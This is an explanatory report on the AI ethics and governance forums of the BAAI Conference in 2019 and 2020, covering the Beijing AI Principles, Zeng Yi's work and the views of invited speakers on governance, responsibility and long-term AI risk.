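# AI ethics and governance forums at the BAAI Conference, 2019 to 2022

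## BAAI, its conference and the Beijing AI Principles

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), or Zhiyuan in Chinese, is a non-profit research institute. Beijing's science and technology commission and the government of Haidian District set it up in November 2018, with support from China's Ministry of Science and Technology. Since 2019 it has held a yearly research meeting, the BAAI Conference, which consists of themed sessions called forums. Most forums deal with technical subjects such as machine learning or chip design. In 2019 one of the nine forums covered the ethics, safety and governance of AI, and the conferences that followed included similar forums.

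Zeng Yi, an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, was a central figure in these sessions. He had led the drafting of the Beijing AI Principles, fifteen short statements on how people should develop, use and govern AI. BAAI released them in May 2019, five months before its first conference. The principles are not binding, but they are the natural standard for assessing the forums because the same institute and the same researcher were central to both.

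### Why a technical institute took up ethics

China's science minister, Wang Zhigang, and Beijing's mayor, Chen Jining, attended BAAI's unveiling on 14 November 2018. Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University, became its first dean (Deng, 2018). The institute's backers included Peking University, Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the companies Baidu, ByteDance, Megvii, Meituan-Dianping and Xiaomi, according to *AI Politics Is Local* (2020), a profile by DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy.

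Most of BAAI's early work was technical. Its research areas were the mathematics of AI, machine learning, chips and system structures, and information search. Its largest programme was a plan to fund 300 scholars for three years, at about US$71,000 each per year. Within its first year, BAAI also had a Research Center for AI Ethics and Safety, directed by Zeng.

Government planning explains much of this. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a national AI development plan that called for a first set of AI laws, ethical norms and security assessments by 2025. The Beijing Zhiyuan Action Plan, which the ministry and the city announced together with BAAI, was a local response and included ethics from the start. Xu Qiang, the city's science commissioner, described four tasks under the plan. DigiChina's list of them includes a joint laboratory for basic questions of ethics, along with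 open-source platforms, talent recruitment and global AI summits.

Reputation also mattered. At the opening of the 2019 conference, Huang presented the ethics centre and the Principles as a "Beijing plan" (北京方案) for guiding the healthy development of AI, according to Huanqiu's *2019北京智源大会在京开幕 中外学术大咖共话人工智能研究前沿* (2019). DigiChina's analysts thought that a leading role in international standards and governance would help China secure a place in future markets. Huang may also have had personal reasons. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* traces his writing on advanced AI and its safety back to 2015, but it is unclear how far that interest shaped the decision to open the centre.

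Jeff Ding, editor of the ChinAI newsletter, wondered in *Dispatch from the Beijing Academy of AI Conference (BAAI) 2019* (2019) what BAAI added to technical research beyond money and publicity, since Megvii had written the paper behind a dataset that BAAI advertised. He specified that this doubt did not extend to ethics and safety.

### Zeng Yi

Zeng is a professor at the Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation and deputy director of its centre for brain-inspired intelligence. Researchers in brain-inspired AI try to build systems from the mechanisms of the brain, whereas mainstream machine learning finds patterns in large amounts of data. Zeng's main project, the Brain-inspired Cognitive Engine, uses spiking neural networks, in which artificial neurons exchange brief pulses much as biological ones do. According to a profile by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge,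 the project's stated goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad, human-level ability.

That goal helps explain why his ethical work looked further ahead than most. From 2018 to 2021 he advised a Cambridge project on paradigms of AGI and their risks, as he records in BrainCog's *Advisory and Working Groups*. His talk in Tokyo in December 2019 included the risks of different paths to AGI and principles for superintelligence, according to the University of Tokyo's *イ・ゼン教授講演会「中国のAI原則」* (2019).

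Before working on the Principles, Zeng had also studied those of other organizations in *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2018), which had science ministry support. He, Enmeng Lu and Cunqing Huangfu collected 27 sets of AI principles from governments, companies and non-profit groups and searched them for common themes. According to a summary in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, they began with ten keywords, including AGI.

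He took on more official posts after 2018, so forum audiences were listening to a member of the bodies that wrote the rules. In 2019 he joined the science ministry's national committee on AI governance and a World Health Organization expert group, and that November he and the philosopher Huw Price launched a China-UK research centre. He joined UNESCO's expert group on AI ethics in 2020 and became chair of an ethics committee at the Academy of Sciences in 2021.

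### The centre's names, and the word *anquan*

English sources use at least three names for BAAI's ethics centre. Huanqiu's October 2019 report gives the Chinese name as 人工智能伦理与安全研究中心, which the University of Tokyo and DigiChina both translated as a centre for AI "Ethics and Safety". The Berggruen Institute's *Yi Zeng*, a biography for a fellowship that ran from 2018 to 2020, already uses "Ethics and Governance". The Leverhulme Centre uses "Ethics and Sustainable Development".

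The "safety" and "governance" labels overlapped for a year or more, and no announcement of a name change is known. A biography at GESDA, a Geneva science foundation, still uses "Ethics and Safety" although it mentions the UNESCO post of 2020. A separate body that Zeng also directs, the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance at the Institute of Automation, adds to the confusion.

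The Chinese name uses *anquan* (安全) for "safety", but the word also means "security". In English, safety usually concerns accidents and unintended harm, while security concerns attackers and theft, so translators have to decide how to render *anquan*. The word appears three times in the fifth of the national governance principles issued in June 2019 by the ministry's expert committee, the 国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会 (2019). DigiChina's *Chinese Expert Group Offers 'Governance Principles' for 'Responsible AI'* (2019) translates it as "secure/safe" in one place, "safety/security" in another and "security" in the last. A talk at a BAAI forum on AI *anquan* might therefore concern hacked models, leaked data or the loss of human control, and which one is clear only from its content.

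### The fifteen principles

BAAI led the release of the Beijing AI Principles on 25 May 2019. The Chinese title, 人工智能北京共识, means "Beijing Consensus on Artificial Intelligence". Peking University, Tsinghua University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industry alliance endorsed the document. TechNode (2019), a news site on Chinese technology, counted Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent among the endorsers. Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019) lists the three firms only as members of the alliance, which is a weaker commitment than endorsing the document themselves.

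The full English text, in the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, has three groups.

| Group | Principles |
|---|---|
| Research and development (7) | Do Good; For Humanity; Be Responsible; Control Risks; Be Ethical; Be Diverse and Inclusive; Open and Share |
| Use (3) | Use Wisely and Properly; Informed-consent; Education and Training |
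| Governance (5) | Optimizing Employment; Harmony and Cooperation; Adaptation and Moderation; Subdivision and Implementation; Long-term Planning |

Much of this was already common in AI ethics frameworks by 2019. *From What to How* (2019), a review of tools for putting AI ethics into practice, found a "remarkable similarity" between the Beijing text and earlier frameworks from Europe and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. A few clauses deserve a closer look because they relate to safety, international rivalry and advanced AI.

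**Control Risks** is the main safety clause. Under it, developers should keep improving the maturity, robustness, reliability and controllability of their systems. (A robust system goes on working when its inputs are unusual or hostile.) The aim, in the English version, is "security" for the data, "safety and security" for the system itself and "safety" for the surroundings in which it operates, so the clause covers both a stolen dataset and a robot that injures a bystander. The Beijing AI Principles do not specify how reliable a system must be before release, or who should check.

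**Harmony and Cooperation** calls for a governance network across disciplines, sectors and regions, partly to avoid a "malicious AI race", which it does not define. A natural reading is a contest in which countries or companies neglect safety, or build AI to harm one another, for fear of falling behind. The principle also calls for sharing experience and facing the effects of AI together, in the spirit of "Optimizing Symbiosis".

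This last expression comes from Zeng's reading of Chinese philosophy. In an essay for the British innovation foundation Nesta, Danit Gal reports that Zeng explains it as harmony, in which forms of life evolve together without competing. In *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society*, Zeng (2020) traced the idea to Confucius and extended it from harmony within the family and the state to harmony between countries and finally between humans and AI. For governance, he proposed that countries look for common views and widen them while keeping their differences under control. The idea is therefore as much diplomatic as technical, and it gives little guidance on what to do when a system's behaviour conflicts with human interests.

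**Long-term Planning** is the most unusual of the fifteen principles. It calls for continued research into the risks of augmented intelligence, AGI and superintelligence, the last meaning AI far beyond human ability. It also says that "strategic designs" should be considered so that AI remains beneficial to society and nature. The Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, which Zeng and his co-authors had included in their comparison, already dealt with superintelligence, so Gal overstated the case in calling the document's long-term outlook unique among global principles. The document was new in that a Chinese institute with government backing put the subject in writing. The clause is mildly worded and places no limit on building such systems, but it is evidence of Chinese institutional interest in AGI risk in May 2019, before chatbots became popular.

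### Voluntary rules and the drafters' answer

Critics usually object that nobody has to follow such documents. *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019), an international survey, found that the Chinese principles of that year lacked legal enforcement, as did guidelines elsewhere. TechNode thought the Beijing text had more substance than the OECD's, but said it lacked concrete steps for implementation and noted that the State Council had neither written nor endorsed it. *From What to How* warned of "ethics bluewashing", in which organisations advertise ethical commitments instead of acting on them.

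The Subdivision and Implementation clause of the Beijing AI Principles calls for more specific and detailed guidelines for particular fields and uses of AI, and for the principles to be applied throughout the life cycle of research, development and application. The neighbouring clause, Adaptation and Moderation, calls for revisions as the technology changes. Under these clauses, the fifteen principles were a starting point for later rules, and a set of principles on AI and children followed in 2020.

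The clause is only a partial answer. It states that general principles need to be translated into practice, but doesn't specify who should write the detailed guidelines, by when, or what happens to a company that ignores them. A draft industry pledge from the same month went further on paper, calling for ethical reviews and industry supervision. Still, DigiChina saw some promise in BAAI's ties to companies, which BAAI might use to work the "still vague" principles into products.

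A harder objection concerns the state's own use of AI, and no guideline for developers could meet it. *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, a June 2021 report from MERICS, a German think tank on China, found a wide gap between principle and practice in many countries, but an especially wide one in China, where the state uses AI for mass surveillance and ethnic profiling. The principle "For Humanity" calls for respect for privacy, dignity and freedom, but none of the fifteen principles mentions state surveillance.

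### The national principles of June 2019

On 17 June 2019, about three weeks after the Beijing release, the science ministry's expert committee published eight governance principles for "responsible AI". The two documents are easy to confuse because they share a drafter and themes such as privacy, fairness, controllability and harmony. The Leverhulme Centre lists Zeng as leader of the Beijing draft and one of the main drafters of the national one.

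The Beijing text came from a research institute and its partners, while MERICS called the national text the most official formulation of China's approach to AI ethics up to that time. Neither was law. The national committee did not issue more specific ethics guidelines until 2021. The MERICS analyst Rebecca Arcesati told the South China Morning Post that before then "we had only seen high-level principles".

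Under the national committee's eighth principle, agile governance, officials should respect how AI develops, find and resolve risks as they arise, and keep improving oversight. The principle also contains the closest counterpart to Long-term Planning, a call to keep researching and anticipating the risks of "increasingly advanced AI", in DigiChina's translation. The words AGI and superintelligence, which Zeng's group had used in the Beijing text, do not appear.

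## The 2019 forum on AI ethics, safety and governance

The first BAAI Conference opened on 31 October 2019 at the China National Convention Center in Beijing and ran for two days. More than 1,500 researchers attended, according to Huanqiu, and the organizers invited over 100 experts from seven countries. BAAI billed the meeting as an AI event for insiders (内行的AI盛会) that would focus on the technology itself.

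Eight of the nine forums fit that description, covering the mathematics of AI, reasoning, chips, language processing, machine learning, information retrieval, brain science and self-driving cars. The ninth was on "AI ethics, safety and governance" (人工智能伦理、安全与治理). The word translated as "safety", *anquan*, can also mean "security", so the title alone doesn't show whether the speakers discussed accidents, hacking or both.

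### What survives of the forum

No programme, talk titles or transcript of the ethics forum has been found, and its chair is unknown. Huanqiu did not mention Zeng Yi in its report, though he directed BAAI's ethics centre and would have been an obvious choice for chair.

Huanqiu named three guests who worked mainly on ethics and governance. Wendell Wallach chaired technology and ethics studies at Yale University's bioethics centre, Jeroen van den Hoven was a professor of ethics at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, and Danit Gal was a researcher at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre. Huanqiu published its report on the opening day, so the list shows only who was due to speak. The report doesn't assign the three to a forum, but they were unlikely to be speaking at any of the other eight forums.

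Wallach, at least, was almost certainly in Beijing. Peking University's *[Beijing Forum 2019] Taking control of the wheel in artificial intelligence* (2019) lists him as a keynote speaker at the opening ceremony of the Beijing Forum. This separate meeting on world affairs opened on 1 November, the second day of the BAAI Conference. An anonymous attendee who wrote about the BAAI Conference for ChinAI confirmed that it included discussions of AI ethics and governance, but did not describe them.

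All three guests set out their views elsewhere around this time. They probably came to the forum with similar views, but those statements are not a record of what they said there.

### Wallach on agile governance

Two weeks after the conference, Wallach explained his approach in a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Machine Ethics and AI Governance with Wendell Wallach* (2019). He started from the Collingridge dilemma. A technology is easiest to regulate early in its development, but at that stage nobody knows much about its effects on society. By the time the effects are clear, people depend on the technology and it is hard to change. Wallach's example was social media, which had become entrenched before anyone understood how people could use it to undermine democracy.

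Wallach and a colleague had proposed "governance coordinating committees" as a solution. Such a committee would follow a field as it developed, bring the interested groups together and note which problems nobody was handling. For each gap, it would look first for a technical solution and then for something companies could do themselves. If neither worked, it would turn to soft law, meaning standards, codes of conduct and other rules without legal force. Wallach wanted people to consider all of these options before turning to legislation and regulators.

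He said that people kept telling him this was a great idea and somebody should do it, but that nobody did. He was therefore organizing an International Congress for the Governance of AI, planned for Prague in April 2020. He had already said that he hoped Chinese researchers would take part, according to *China hosts conference to promote AI ethical standards* (2019), a Xinhua report in China Daily.

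Wallach called this work "agile governance", including in the title of a talk at a machine learning conference that December (Wallach, 2019, *Beyond Principles and Policy Proposals*). A Beijing audience would have recognized the phrase from the national principles of June 2019. CyberBRICS's *Reflecting on Chinese Artificial Intelligence and National Responsible Innovation* associates it with Chinese government institutions that wanted to keep AI beneficial to society.

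In both versions, oversight should change with the technology. But the Chinese principle is addressed to officials, while Wallach's committee would start with researchers, companies and other interested groups and turn to state regulation later. The committee would coordinate but couldn't compel anyone to do anything, a weakness critics also found in the Beijing AI Principles.

Wallach had worked for years on machine ethics, the study of how to build moral decision-making into computers and robots. In the interview he described three levels of it:

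- **Operational morality:** the designers can foresee more or less every situation the system will meet, and they program its responses in advance.
- **Functional morality:** the designers can no longer foresee every situation, so the system needs ethical routines of its own.
- **Full moral agency:** the highest level, far beyond any existing machine.

He contrasted this gradual approach with early work on value alignment, in which researchers assumed a highly intelligent system and asked how to make its values match human values. Wallach thought both fields had done things in the wrong order, because researchers had built very little that worked. Highly intelligent machines did not exist yet, and he was more concerned that people were already handing decisions to systems that could not make them well.

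### Van den Hoven on responsibility and design

Van den Hoven's main idea was that engineers should build values into a technology from the start. In *Ethics on the AI Drawing Board*, a July 2019 interview from the Delft Design for Values Institute, he argued that a product should have moral specifications as well as technical ones, including a statement of who is responsible for what.

The Berggruen Institute's *AI Ethics* summarizes a public talk at Peking University in which he made the argument at more length. The summary is undated, but the talk belonged to a series that began in March 2019, according to the Berggruen Institute's *Berggruen Seminar Series*. He could therefore have given it on the same visit as the BAAI Conference or on a different one.

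In the talk he insisted that people, never the AI, are responsible for the harm an AI system does. He compared blaming the system to blaming Frankenstein's monster instead of Dr Frankenstein, and to the medieval church courts' practice of finding objects guilty of crimes. He also wanted engineers to prevent moral dilemmas where they could. An engineer faced with the trolley problem, in which a runaway vehicle will kill one group of people or another, would design better brakes rather than ask, as a philosopher does, whom to save.

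Much of the talk was about excuses. Van den Hoven listed four grounds on which people deny responsibility, and he wanted designers to remove each of them:

| Excuse | The problem in AI | What design should do |
|---|---|---|
| "I did not know" | Nobody can see how the system reached its output | Make systems easier to understand, reduce bias and give people a way to reverse harmful decisions |
| "I had no control" | Crashes of self-driving cars and of the Boeing 737 MAX | Establish meaningful human control before the technology is used |
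| "I had no choice" | Systems that steer people's behaviour by suggestion, or "big nudging" | Protect people's freedom to choose |
| "I had no privacy" | Social media reveals people's behaviour and identity | Protect privacy, so that people can act on their own moral judgement |

Van den Hoven added the idea of second-order responsibility, the responsibility to make sure that other people can meet their own responsibilities. Nuclear safety depends on the chief scientists, but also on the makers of the instruments, the people who ship the materials and the guards at the gate. He thought the same applied to AI, because the algorithm is only a small part of the system.

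Van den Hoven's approach addresses a gap in the Control Risks clause, which does not say who should check a system. The industries he cited, such as aviation and pharmaceuticals, have detailed rules about this. His approach is less convincing for systems whose behavior their designers cannot predict. Wallach thought machines would need ethical routines in such cases. A designer may be fully responsible for such a system and still be unable to prevent the harm.

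Van den Hoven told the Dutch interviewer that Europe was "in the lead", not behind the United States and China, because its ethical values would make the difference in future. The month before, in the Xinhua report, he had said he and Wallach agreed that more cooperation with China on AI ethics was needed. Huang Tiejun, like van den Hoven, presented ethics as a local strength when he called the Principles a "Beijing plan".

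### Gal and Zeng on tools and partners

Gal, whose essay for Nesta had discussed Zeng's idea of symbiosis, compared attitudes to AI in China, Japan and South Korea in a book chapter that she first posted in June 2019. *Perspectives and Approaches in AI Ethics* (Gal, 2019) placed the three countries on a scale from AI as a tool to AI as a partner. South Korean policy opposed the idea of AI partners, although popular culture explored it. Japan's official principles were moving towards the tool end, while Japanese society sought partner-like robots. Chinese policy was moving towards guidelines that treat AI as a tool, but local practices and culture included experiments with physical and even spiritual partnership.

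She also identified an "Anthropomorphized Tools Paradox". AI systems and robots are tools, she wrote, but people increasingly perceive them as partners. Heath (2020) opened a summary of the chapter for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute with this point. Gal linked both the paradox and the objectification of women in the design of such machines to what she called "antisocial" technology.

The Beijing AI Principles contain both attitudes on her scale. The Control Risks clause treats AI as a tool that developers must keep controllable, while "Optimizing Symbiosis" is closer to partnership because it describes a relationship between humans and AI.

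Zeng also leaned towards partnership in his own research. On 3 November, two days after the BAAI Conference ended, he spoke at the Beijing Forum about giving a robot a "self-model", which in robotics usually means an internal representation of the robot's body and actions. Peking University reported that he aimed to instil human values in AI, not to create self-consciousness. He expected this to improve decisions by systems such as self-driving cars. He also discussed the Chinese principle of harmony (和) and the AI principles published earlier that year.

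It is unclear from this short report how a robot would get from a model of itself to human values. Perhaps a machine needs to distinguish itself from others before it can take their interests into account. Wallach would have classed the project as machine ethics, a field that in his assessment had produced almost no working systems. Zeng's talk is the closest available record of what he was arguing that weekend, but he may have chosen a different subject for BAAI's own audience.

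### Li Meng, Huang Tiejun and strong AI

The opening speeches of the BAAI Conference are better recorded than the ethics forum. Li Meng, a vice-minister of science and technology, said that "strong AI", a term close in meaning to AGI, was still quite remote. "Weak AI", which handles particular tasks, accounted for most applications.

Li warned against two mistakes. The first, which he called 泛化 (roughly, "generalizing"), was to take the present for the future and so underrate AI's strategic importance. The second, 神化 ("deifying"), was to take the future for the present, and so expect strong AI very soon and become afraid.

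The Principles call for research into the risks of AGI and superintelligence but give no date for either, so they don't contradict Li. Someone can believe strong AI is decades away and still want researchers to study its dangers. In his speech, Li also praised the national governance principles, which contain a similar call.

Li and the Principles differ on what to do in the meantime. Li advised persisting with basic research and core technologies when AI was booming, and extending its applications when interest fell. He then asked for attention to AI's effects on ethics, law and society, but did not mention the risks of strong AI. An official who followed his advice would have had little reason to fund work on those risks, whereas the Principles treat that work as already necessary. Under the Collingridge dilemma, early action is easier, which favours the Principles, but research on a technology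 that nobody has built involves a lot of guesswork.

Zhu Songchun, then at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave a talk at the opening on moving towards general AI "from big data to big tasks". Huang, BAAI's head, told the audience that AI was still at an early stage and needed solid foundations. When he reviewed BAAI's first year, he mentioned the ethics centre and the Principles after the 69 scholars it had selected, its joint laboratories with Megvii and the online retailer JD.com, and two datasets.

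Huang was much more pessimistic two days later, in a talk at the Beijing Forum on 2 November called "Awesome 2045-Strong AI may arrive on time". According to Peking University's *[Beijing Forum 2019] Preparing for the rise of artificial intelligence* (2019), he doubted people's ability to control AI in the future and feared that its progress would threaten human beings. "On time" may refer to the American futurist Ray Kurzweil's prediction that the "singularity", a point at which machine intelligence far exceeds our own, would come in 2045.

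A date 26 years away is compatible with Li's view that strong AI was remote. But Li attributed the fear of strong AI to a belief that it was about to arrive, and Huang feared it even if it was decades away. Huang also co-wrote *Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China* (Wu, Huang and Gong, 2020), which surveyed the country's ethical guidelines and its projects to develop technology for governing AI.

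Other speakers at the Beijing Forum disagreed about how much attention the distant future deserved. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh warned against AI "alarmism", and the legal scholar Mark McKenna wanted more work on "current and tractable problems" such as the use of AI in policing. Huw Price, Zeng's partner in the new China-UK research centre, argued that most of the AI revolution was still to come, and that universities were well placed to prepare for it because they can work on long time horizons.

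### The ChinAI dispatch

English-speaking readers learned about the conference mainly as a technology policy story. The anonymous contributor to ChinAI translated excerpts from four opening speeches, by Li, Huang, Beijing's vice-mayor Yin Yong, and Gao Wen, who directed the Peng Cheng Lab in Shenzhen. The excerpts included nothing from the ethics forum.

The contributor was most interested in efforts to recruit talent and to reduce China's dependence on American software. For example, Gao's laboratory was building a code-sharing site, largely in case the United States cut off access to GitHub, the American site that most programmers use. The contributor doubted that the new site would achieve much, since researchers prefer to use the same tools as their collaborators.

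Jeff Ding doubted BAAI's technical value, including that of the joint laboratories. He asked why Megvii and JD.com would not simply work with Tsinghua or another university. His self-described "cynical take" was that BAAI mostly let officials believe they were doing "cool AI things". He found the Peng Cheng Lab more interesting because it gave researchers access to large amounts of computing power, which they lacked.

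When Ding exempted BAAI's ethics and safety work, he referred readers to an earlier issue of ChinAI that had covered the Beijing AI Principles, so his exemption rested on the published document and not on the forum. His praise was also fairly weak: he wrote only that he was not denying that BAAI did good work in that area.

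## The 2020 online forum and the move from principles to practice

The second BAAI Conference ran from 21 to 24 June 2020, entirely online because of the pandemic. Its theme was "the Next Decade of AI", and about 150,000 people watched the opening ceremony, according to *2020 BAAI Conference opens online* (Foreign Affairs Office of Beijing Municipal Government, 2020). The conference had 19 forums, up from nine, with new ones on medicine, pandemic response and women in AI.

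The ethics forum's title changed from "ethics, safety and governance" in 2019 to "ethics, governance and sustainable development" (人工智能伦理、治理与可持续发展) in 2020, dropping the ambiguous word *anquan*. BAAI's ethics centre seems to have changed its name similarly. In an article for Huanqiu, written in or after June 2020, Zeng Yi signed as head of BAAI's centre for AI ethics and sustainable development.

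### The forum and the safety session

The only known speaker at the ethics forum is Christoph Lütge, a business ethicist at the Technical University of Munich (TUM). According to TUM, he gave an online lecture on "AI and Sustainability" on 22 June. BAAI's advance notice, *与6位图灵奖得主和100多位专家共同探讨人工智能的下一个十年*, lists the forum but not its chair or speakers. No full programme or recording has been found.

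Safety did appear elsewhere on the schedule. Meituan Technology Team's *2020 Beijing Zhiyuan AI Conference*, an abridged announcement from engineers at the delivery company, mentions a closing session on "AI safety, privacy, and interpretability". (Interpretability research tries to explain why a model produces a given output.) The announcement is the only known record of the session. It names no participants and invites readers to register, so it shows only what the organizers planned.

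It is unknown whether the forum and the closing session shared any speakers. Both probably covered some of the same questions, because the Beijing AI Principles also address privacy and call for AI that is easier to explain. The organizers may have come to see safety as a technical subject for the whole conference and ethics as a question of AI's benefits to society, but two forum titles and one line of an announcement are weak evidence for this.

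Ethical questions also reached at least one technical forum, on information search. According to BAAI's abstracts for 23 June, Jian Pei of Simon Fraser University planned to discuss how search engines were changing the way people think, which raised problems of fairness, privacy and culture that went far beyond technology. Huan Liu of Arizona State University planned to talk about disinformation on social media. Bing Liu of Peking University wrote that self-driving cars and chatbots seemed to need human-level intelligence to work well, and that existing algorithms could not provide it.

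### Zeng's "harmonious AI"

Zeng's thinking that year is much better documented than the forum. In November 2020 he spoke to the German Ethics Council, which advises Germany's government and parliament, and his slides are available. They date from five months after the forum, so he may have argued something different in June.

On one slide, Zeng compared visions of what AI should be, ranging from "human centric" to "ecology/cosmos centric". The table shows six of them. He gave only the names and examples, and the last column adds the usual meaning of each term.

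| Vision | Zeng's examples | Usual meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Human-centred AI | Stanford, Japan | AI should serve people and extend their abilities |
| Trustworthy AI | The EU's expert group | AI should be lawful, ethical and robust |
| Beneficial AI | Future of Life Institute, MIT | Researchers should aim for AI that is good for humanity, and not only for more capable AI |
| Human-compatible AI | University of California, Berkeley | Machines should serve human preferences while remaining uncertain what those are |
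| Friendly AI | Machine Intelligence Research Institute | A superintelligence must have goals that are good for humans |
| Harmonious AI | None | Humans and AI should live and develop together |

The Beijing AI Principles appear on the slide under another heading, "AI for Sustainable Development", next to China's national governance committee and the United Arab Emirates. Zeng himself proposed Harmonious AI, another name for what the Principles call "Optimizing Symbiosis". It needed some translation into Berlin's terms, and he related the Confucian idea to the Japanese concept of *wa* (harmony within a group) and to the African philosophy of Ubuntu, which he summed up as "I am because we are".

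In the other five visions, human interests are the standard for judging AI, but the goal of Harmonious AI is the relationship between humans and AI. Zeng expected humans to become more like machines and machines more like humans, until both were "Super Intelligent Conscious Living Becomings". If machines did become conscious, their interests might matter too.

Zeng acknowledged that no such machine existed: "We do not have machines that understand." His example was the software Chinese delivery companies used to plan riders' routes. When some riders delivered faster, the system required the same speed of everyone and fined those who were late, so riders broke traffic rules and risked their lives. Zeng argued that the system did not understand what speeding meant for a rider or what it means to kill someone.

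Zeng then quoted the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that we should make sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Researchers now call this problem alignment, although Zeng did not use the word on his slides. It is also a problem about human purposes, which the other visions handle better than harmony does. Understanding alone would not have protected the riders, because managers had decided to reward speed and fine delay. One of the articles Zeng cited was about Meituan, a financial backer of BAAI.

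### From 76 sets of principles to governance

Zeng's group had compared 27 sets of AI principles in 2018. By the end of October 2020, Zeng had counted at least 76 worldwide. None covered more than 70% of the detailed topics he thought relevant, and he concluded that the documents should complement one another instead of competing.

This is a reasonable argument against looking for one perfect list, but coverage is a weak measure of agreement. Two documents can both cover privacy but conflict on whether the police may search a database of faces. Combining all 76 would cover more topics but would not resolve such conflicts.

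Zeng also named seven components of "agile AI governance": law, development principles, ethical norms, industry conventions, technical guidelines, best practice, and national or international standards. Some are much more binding than others. A court can enforce a law and a customer can write a technical standard into a contract, but a company that ignores an ethical norm risks little more than its reputation. Zeng did not explain on the slides how a norm should become a standard or a law, or who would decide. Wallach's version of agile governance included a coordinating committee that would look for gaps.

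His example of agile governance in practice was the use of AI against COVID-19. He noted that very few AI applications have an end date announced before anyone uses them. In the Huanqiu article, he explained that Chinese rules allowed only the necessary departments to use personal data from the pandemic and required fresh consent for any later use. He also cited a survey of 1,137 people in which respondents still cared about privacy during the pandemic. He did not name anyone to make sure that the organizations holding the data respect an end date, and without such enforcement the date does not protect people.

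### The principles for children

BAAI and its partners released the *Beijing Principles* on AI for children on 14 September 2020. This was the clearest attempt that year to carry out the Subdivision and Implementation clause, which calls for more specific guidelines. Younas and Babadjanova report in *Beijing Consensus of Artificial Intelligence for Children* that Zeng was concerned because online courses, games and other software were bringing more children into contact with AI, and children are less able than adults to recognize its risks. He also saw room to apply general principles to particular technologies and groups of people.

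The document has 19 principles under four themes: children-centred values, children's rights, the responsibilities of developers, and governance. The full text, in the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Artificial Intelligence for Children*, shows how the drafters adapted the general principles of 2019:

- **Control Risks:** the children's version asks for higher standards than the general one, because researchers still know little about AI's effects on children and because children's behaviour is hard to predict.
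- **Informed consent:** guardians must agree before anyone collects a child's data. Children and guardians should also be able to refuse, delete data and withdraw permission later.
- **Transparency:** developers should fit their explanations to a child's age. They should also tell children when they are dealing with a machine or with content that is not real.

The requirement that a chatbot for children identify itself as a machine is specific enough to check, but "higher standards" is much harder to check without a figure or a test. The document also calls for laws, strict review and severe punishment for people who use AI to violate children's rights. The 2019 principles made no such demand, though legislators would still have to act on it.

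Zeng strongly disliked the use of cameras in classrooms to read pupils' faces and emotions. He told the German Ethics Council that it had worsened relations between teachers and pupils, and he imagined a student who, after 18 years under such a system, would have no wish to study AI. In the Huanqiu article he added that the cameras could invade pupils' privacy even if they read expressions accurately.

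The children's principles do not mention the practice. A critic could cite the clauses on dignity and privacy, but a company could reply that its cameras improve the quality of education, which the principles also support, and that the parents have agreed. Zeng himself showed "the other side" in Germany, with examples of AI for detecting bullying. The endorsers included Megvii, which sells facial recognition, and the tutoring company TAL. Such firms might have found a clear ban harder to sign.

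Zeng reportedly said that no AI principles for children existed anywhere else. If so, that changed the same month, when UNICEF (2020), the UN children's agency, produced a draft of its *Policy Guidance on AI for Children*. The draft describes nine requirements and tools for putting them into practice, and UNICEF invited comments on it until 16 October.

### AI for the Sustainable Development Goals

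The UN's Sustainable Development Goals are targets for 2030 on subjects such as hunger, health, education and climate. In the Huanqiu article, Zeng proposed that China support the use of AI for these goals by setting up a think tank, an online library of examples, shared resources and a research programme open to applicants worldwide. He especially wanted to support poorer countries, since AI was advancing fastest in rich countries and could widen the gap between rich and poor ones.

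By November he was presenting an AI4SDGs Cooperation Network, and Fabrizio Hochschild, a UN under-secretary-general, had taken part in the launch of a related think tank. The slides do not list the network's members or projects, so it is hard to judge how active it was in its first year. Responsible AI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng*, a more recent biography, still describes him as the network's leader, so it did last, at least in name.

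Zeng argued that a system does not support a goal simply because it operates in the same field. Software that improves teaching may never reach pupils in remote mountain areas, and smartphone health codes exclude many old people. Automation that replaces workers conflicts with the goal of decent work. He thought that an application should benefit society and the environment over the long term to count as sustainable.

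That standard is hard to apply consistently. Zeng rejected facial recognition in the classroom, but he listed it as a way to promote peace and justice when the authorities use it to find missing children and criminals or to protect social and national security. He did not discuss a state using the same cameras to track a minority or its critics, the main concern in MERICS's later report on China.

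### Mistrust, values and cooperation

Zeng's international work rested on an argument that he and four researchers from Cambridge and Beijing published in May 2020. *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2020) argues that people often underestimate how much of the mistrust between East Asia and the West comes from misunderstanding rather than real disagreement. The paper drew on a July 2019 workshop with scholars from Britain, China and Japan.

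They gave two main examples of misunderstanding. The first was data privacy. Western observers often assume that China cares little about it, but the Chinese government had banned more than 100 apps for privacy violations. Chinese observers tend to overlook how much Europe and the United States differ on privacy. The second was China's social credit system, which Western reports often describe as a single score for every citizen. It was actually a collection of separate systems, and most of the scores came from financial institutions.

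ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues accepted that some disagreements are about values, including those over the relationship between the individual, society and the state; the degree of integration between civilian, private and military sectors; and some questions of social policy.

The privacy dispute, however, belongs partly in this second group. Western critics worry mainly about what the Chinese state does with data, and a ban on apps shows only that the state restrains companies. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, imposed the ban. The authors also mentioned the tracking of Uighur Muslims as a source of mistrust, and better information about the tracking could easily make that mistrust worse.

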